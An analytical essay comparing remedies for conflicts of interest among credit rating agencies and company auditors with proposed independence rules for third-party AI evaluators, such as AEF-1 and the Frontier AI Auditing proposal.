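An agency that doesn't win a deal usually can't see the loans behind it, so it can't warn investors that a rival has been too generous. The SEC tried to change that by amending Rule 17g-5, effective June 2010. A bank that hires an agency to rate a structured security must put everything it gives that agency on a password-protected website, where any other NRSRO can read it. A banker who shops for a lenient rating then risks another agency publishing a harsher one.

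Hardly any agency used the data to publish a rating. Suppose that rating a mortgage deal costs $100,000 in analysts' time and that issuers pay $300,000 for it. The hired agency makes $200,000, while an agency that rates the same deal uninvited loses $100,000. A harsh uninvited rating also annoys a bank whose next deal the agency would like to win. Uninvited agencies had no right to question the banker, and they had little time because a deal can go on sale within weeks. To keep agencies from browsing the websites just to study their rivals' business, the SEC also required any agency that opened the files on ten or more securities in a year to rate at least a tenth of them. Some agencies instead published critical comments on deals they had lost. This cost less than a rating, but readers could reasonably wonder whether a losing bidder was being fair.

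The equivalent in AI would be to let several evaluators examine the same model with the same access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the full text of the September letter, calls for this and for evaluators to be free to say publicly where they disagree. The Forum is a group of evaluators formed in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. Its proposal has a better chance of working than Rule 17g-5 did, because donors already pay some evaluators for work that no developer has commissioned.

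If three evaluators work independently and each has a 40 percent chance of noticing a hidden weakness, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one will notice it. An evaluator tempted to leave the weakness out would also have to worry that another might report it. Equal access therefore discourages evaluators from catering to the firm, as well as discouraging the firm from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

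It works less well if the evaluators are similar. Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the Forum, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's twelve members belong to one network, with the same charitable funders and people who move between them. One METR board member, for instance, used to advise Transluce. Such ties don't show that anyone has softened a verdict. But three evaluators with similar donors, training and tests will tend to miss the same things, and the 78 percent would then be too high.

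### Verdicts the client didn't use

Rating shopping works only if investors don't know which agencies the issuer consulted. In June 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, persuaded the three big agencies to charge for each stage of their work on mortgage securities, so a bank would owe a fee even if it took the deal elsewhere. They also agreed to publish regular lists of the deals they had reviewed. Banks had almost stopped issuing these securities by then, so the agreement expired after three and a half years without a real test.

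In October 2009 the SEC proposed that companies disclose any preliminary ratings they had obtained before a public sale, but it never adopted the rule. Since its first rating regulation, passed in 2009, the European Union has required agencies to disclose which structured securities they looked at for an initial review or a preliminary rating, whether or not the issuer then hired them. In 2013 the EU extended this to other borrowers and securities. Investors can see from these lists which deals an agency examined but didn't rate, but not necessarily what grade it would have given.

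Even complete disclosure would probably have done little about the CDOs of 2006, since Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found little hidden disagreement between Moody's and S&P. Bankers could also learn an agency's view without asking for it, because the agencies released software versions of their CDO models. A banker could adjust a deal until the software produced the desired rating.

AI developers can do the same with any test whose questions are public. A developer could run five evaluators' published tests in-house, see which one its model passes by the widest margin, and commission only that evaluator. Requiring the developer to disclose every evaluation it commissions would not reveal this, because it commissioned only one. Private test questions, like those AVERI used in its audit of Google DeepMind, would make the result much harder to predict.

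### Analysts and salespeople

After the crisis, the SEC barred anyone who helps determine a rating from discussing the fee for it. Since June 2015, rules required by the Dodd-Frank Act have barred analysts from taking any part in sales and prohibited sales considerations from influencing a rating. An analyst who doesn't know or care what a client pays should have less reason to please it.

Enforcement cases suggest that agencies find it hard to keep ratings separate from sales. In 2020 Morningstar's rating agency paid $3.5 million because its analysts had been marketing to potential clients, including by offering them preliminary ratings. In 2022 S&P paid $20 million over a 2017 mortgage deal. It had given the issuer early feedback with a calculation error, and its commercial staff spent several days pressing the analysts to rate the deal in line with the mistake. S&P reported the incident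 itself, which is a point in favour of the rule, since nobody would have had a reason to report the same pressure in 2006.

Separating ratings from sales can't stop an analyst from caring about market share. A manager who wants a busy department can loosen a method without hearing from anyone in sales. The SEC found that in 2011 S&P told investors it was using one method to rate certain commercial mortgage securities while using a looser one. In January 2015 S&P agreed to pay $77 million to the SEC and two states, and to stop rating that kind of security for a year.

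An AI evaluator could likewise separate the people who negotiate contracts and access from those who write the findings. This is a good practice, but it will achieve little in such small organizations. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that Apollo Research had only 15 to 20 staff, and in a group that size everyone knows which developer could deny them access next year.

### Consulting for audit clients

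Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 in response to the Enron scandal. The act bars a listed company's auditor from also selling it certain other services, including bookkeeping, designing its financial computer systems and valuing its assets. It also requires a committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, to hire the auditor.

The ban reduces but does not eliminate what an auditor can lose by being strict. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, about $25 million of it for the audit and $27 million for other work. If the ban had applied, Andersen would still have had $25 million a year to lose.

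Researchers have had trouble showing that consulting corrupted audits. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that didn't. They found no clear link between corrections and fees for designing financial systems, one of the services the Act banned. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors, which the Act still allows, corrected their accounts less often, while those that bought other, unspecified services corrected them more often. These are only correlations, and a badly run company might buy more advice of every kind. Still, they suggest that the ban did less than its supporters hoped, and that auditors learn useful things about a client from some extra work.

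Since 2010, a similar rule has barred rating agencies from rating a security after advising the issuer on how to structure it. But they may still tell a banker what grade a proposed structure would get, so the banker can revise the structure until it would get AAA, which is in effect a way of receiving advice.

For AI, Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting. Accenture would find this as hard to respect as the similar condition in the September letter. A ban on mixing the two is easier to justify for AI than the accounting evidence alone suggests, because almost any large company will soon want to sell products based on frontier models. A hiring committee is also worth copying. A developer's managers want to release the model, so it would be better for independent directors to choose the evaluator, although they too answer to the company's owners.

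### Rotation and jobs with the client

Rotation is the usual remedy for familiarity, and it can also reduce catering. In the earlier example of a ten-year client worth $5 million a year, a five-year limit would cut the fees at risk after a harsh first report from $45 million to $20 million. A harsh report in the fifth year would put no future fees at risk.

The European Commission proposed broad rotation of rating agencies in 2011, but the regulation that passed in 2013 required it only for re-securitizations, such as CDOs made from other structured securities. An agency may rate new re-securitizations backed by the same originator's assets for at most four years, and then must take a break. Hardly anyone was still creating these products by then, and the EU has banned most of them since 2019, so the rule now applies to almost nothing. An earlier EU rule requires individual analysts to rotate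 and limits the lead analyst to four years with a client.

Company audits provide a better test because Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically since the 1970s, and every nine years in recent decades. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that new auditors worked about 17 percent more hours than normal in their first year and charged about 16 percent less. Audit quality was lower in the first three years than later. The early discount is worrying because a firm that takes a client at a loss needs to keep that client long enough to recover the money.

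Rotating analysts may work better than rotating agencies. Fracassi, Petry and Tate (2016), in *Does Rating Analyst Subjectivity Affect Corporate Debt Pricing?*, compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company at the same time. Analysts became more optimistic and less accurate the longer they had covered a company. A new analyst at the same agency can read the old files, while a new agency has to start again. For embedded AI evaluators, this suggests keeping the same evaluation organization but changing the staff it places inside a developer every year or two. Rotating whole organizations isn't practical yet because so few evaluators can do the work.

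A job offer can sway an analyst more than years of acquaintance with a company. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before leaving, these analysts rated their future employers higher than other agencies did, but they weren't unusually generous to the other companies they covered, so general optimism is unlikely to explain the higher ratings. When a company hires an analyst who rated it, the Dodd-Frank Act now requires the agency to review the analyst's last year of ratings of that company and correct any that the conflict influenced.

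### Making assessors liable

An assessor that can be sued for careless work should take more care, whoever pays it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, an accountant whose opinion appears in the official documents for a public sale of securities must consent to being named as an expert, and investors can sue if the opinion is misleading. In 1982, the SEC exempted recognized rating agencies through Rule 436(g). The Dodd-Frank Act repealed the exemption, effective 22 July 2010.

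The agencies refused to be named in the offering documents. This stopped public sales of securities backed by car loans and similar debts, because SEC rules required the documents to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, and issuers couldn't include a rating without the agency's consent. On the day the repeal took effect, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they wouldn't recommend action against issuers that left the ratings out. They first allowed this for six months, and in November extended it indefinitely. Repealing the exemption left the agencies no more exposed to liability than before, because their ratings no longer appeared in the documents.

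Because the market had no other suppliers, three companies were able to make the regulator back down within a day. A law that made AI evaluators liable as experts might get the same response, since two or three refusals could leave a developer with nobody to hire.

Ordinary lawsuits have sometimes worked, but slowly. In 2012 an Australian court held S&P liable to a group of local councils that had bought notes rated AAA six years earlier and lost more than 90 percent of their money. The judge found that no reasonably competent agency could have given that rating. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2014.

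*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act made agencies easier to sue and punish. The agencies gave lower ratings after the Act, but the ratings were not more accurate. More of them were false warnings, meaning junk ratings for bonds that didn't default within a year. Downgrades also moved bond and share prices less, which suggests that investors learned less from them.

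Ratings can become stricter and less useful at the same time. Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies will default next year. An agency rates 200 companies as junk, including 18 of those 20, so a junk-rated company has a 9 percent chance of default. Fearing lawsuits, the agency then downgrades another 40 companies to junk, all of them healthy. The extra warnings don't help investors identify any more defaults, and a junk-rated company's chance of default falls to 7.5 percent.

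The changes were largest in industries where Fitch had little business, and where Moody's and S&P therefore had the most valuable reputations to protect. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies were protecting themselves rather than working harder. Their study allows for the business cycle, but it covers only a short period after the Act, when few companies were defaulting. It also covers corporate bonds, where issuers' payments had inflated ratings only slightly. deHaan (2017), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, found that corporate ratings improved after the crisis, and Huang and Wang's results on fraud suggest the same for S&P. Fear of punishment evidently made the agencies stricter, but researchers disagree about whether it improved their ratings.

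AI evaluators would find it even easier to be defensive. If missing a danger could bankrupt an evaluator but a false alarm carried no penalty, it would attach a warning to every model, and developers and governments would soon stop reading the warnings. An evaluator should be liable for skipping work it promised to do, which a court can check, but not for every danger it missed despite careful testing.

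### AEF-1

In 2025, staff of METR, Transluce, AVERI and other evaluators wrote their own rules, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AEF-1 as a standard on independence, access and transparency. An evaluator fills in a checklist and publishes it with its evaluation report. The checklist covers, among other things, who did the work, what they could see and any limits on publication. Under the standard, the developer must not control the evaluator, payment must not depend on the results, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, have used or adopted AEF-1.

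Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the most detailed criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, comparing AEF-1 with the conflict rules of medical and scientific journals. AEF-1 requires evaluators to say whether anyone on the team works for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation. It doesn't specifically cover jobs they recently left or hope to get, while the journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous four years. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still truthfully answer no to the AEF-1 question. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, so METR apparently told readers more than the checklist required. But a standard should work for evaluators that are less forthcoming, and the study of departing rating analysts suggests that a future job is one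 of the worst conflicts to leave out.

He also notes that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a developer's *competitor* from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't rule out the work. This conflict could make an evaluator too harsh, so strictness alone doesn't prove independence. When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, they sensibly let a panel member with ties to a rival product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

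Most of AEF-1's conflict rules require disclosure, and disclosure can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this by having volunteers guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. They suggested about $20 on average if they could hide this incentive, and about $24 if they had to reveal it. Having warned the volunteers, they may have felt free to exaggerate. The volunteers didn't discount the advice enough, and they earned less than those who weren't told about the conflict. The experiment was very different from an AI audit, and professional readers such as insurers might do better. But disclosing in a checklist that an evaluator earns 40 percent of its income from one developer doesn't reduce that income or the developer's power to withdraw it.

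AEF-1's other weakness is that evaluators judge their own compliance. NPR reports that the Forum's chair is head of governance at Transluce, one of the organizations the standard applies to. Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to check whether assessments meet the standard. The EU may eventually write official requirements. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), its AI Office invited experts to a workshop, planned for July 2026, on how independent and qualified outside evaluators must be under the EU's code of practice. The office has since presented a report on the workshop.

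### Limits on equity and dependence

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, goes further than disclosure. Lead auditors could not hold direct shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before working on an audit. A public register would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

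Brundage and colleagues allow some exceptions because so many experts have worked for developers. A recent employee might, for example, do narrow technical work as a subcontractor but not lead the audit. They admit that such a person could do all the real work while a nominal leader signs the report. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings personally, a practice they say has improved company audits.

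An audit firm should also not depend too heavily on one client. Accounting rules often set the warning level at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. Suppose an AI evaluator has five frontier developers as clients and each pays it $4 million. Each then provides 20 percent of its income, which is above both levels. The evaluator would need another $20 million from elsewhere to bring each client down to 10 percent, or almost $7 million to bring each down to 15 percent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher. That would be unfortunate, because an evaluator with only a few possible clients needs the protection more than an accounting firm does. Donations or public money could provide the extra income.

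Their proposal for standard public contract terms is meant to limit developers' ability to shop around for an evaluator. If every evaluator gets the same access and publication rights, a developer can't choose the one willing to accept the least, but it could still choose the one with the easiest tests. The proposal also recommends fixing the tests and the pass mark in writing before the results arrive, which would make it harder for an evaluator to move a threshold in the client's favour afterwards.

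Brundage and colleagues don't claim that any of this is enough. They warn that competition for developers' contracts could reduce auditing to "rubber stamping", and they wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. That deadline is weeks away, and Anthropic still pays Accenture directly under the largest new contract in the field.

### Reporting what the developer refused

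Some evaluators can now say publicly what a developer refused to show them, as Transluce can in its pilot with OpenAI. METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of this disclosure. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers also learned that Anthropic's redactions had kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details could help others speed up as well, which may be true, but readers can't test that claim.

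Auditors of company accounts can't give a clean opinion if the company withholds important evidence. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse inferences when a developer refuses access without a good reason. Suppose a developer grants 18 of an evaluator's 20 requests and refuses the two about models it uses only internally. An evaluator that only reports the refusals can still call the company's safeguards sound overall. Under adverse inference, it would have to treat the safeguards on the internal models as unproven, so the developer would lose something by refusing. Someone other than the developer would have to decide which refusals are justified, and Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration.

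### Which problem each rule addresses

The main defences against shopping are giving several evaluators equal access and disclosing unused verdicts. Rotation and waiting periods deal with familiarity, and most of the other rules try to reduce catering. Disclosing financial dependence or reporting what the developer refused does not reduce any of these three problems unless someone acts on the information.

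The rules do least to protect evaluators from losing future work. An evaluator could satisfy AEF-1, own no shares, sell no consulting and report every refusal, and the developer could still decline to invite it back. The AI Evaluator Forum recognizes this and asks for funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report. An evaluator with a long contract that the developer can't cancel would still want it renewed.

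| Remedy | Mechanism | Record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open data for other assessors | A rival can expose a lenient verdict | Agencies published hardly any ratings under Rule 17g-5 | Nobody pays the rival, unless donors do |
| Disclosure of unused verdicts | Readers can allow for shopping | EU rule in force; the SEC never adopted its version | Clients can predict verdicts without asking |
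| Analysts kept apart from sales | Analysts have less reason to please clients | Several violations since 2015 | Analysts still know who the clients are |
| Ban on consulting | Less income to lose after a harsh verdict | Weak evidence that consulting harmed audits | The audit fee remains at risk |
| Rotation | Ends familiarity and caps future fees | EU rating rule barely used; lower quality after changes of auditor in Italy | New assessors must learn the client from scratch |
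| Waiting periods and reviews after job moves | A future employer can't reward leniency unnoticed | Strong evidence of the problem, little on the cure | Few AI experts have no ties to developers |
| Expert liability | Careless work becomes expensive | Agencies refused to be named and the SEC gave way | Encourages refusals and defensive warnings |
| Disclosure of conflicts, as in AEF-1 | Readers can discount the verdict | Backfired in a laboratory experiment | Leaves the conflict in place |
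| Limits on shares and on income from one client | The assessor can afford to lose the client | Standard in accounting, untested in AI | Too few frontier developers to spread income |
| Reporting refusals, with adverse inference | Refusing access costs the developer a clean verdict | Normal in accounting; AI evaluators only report refusals so far | Needs a neutral judge of which refusals are justified |
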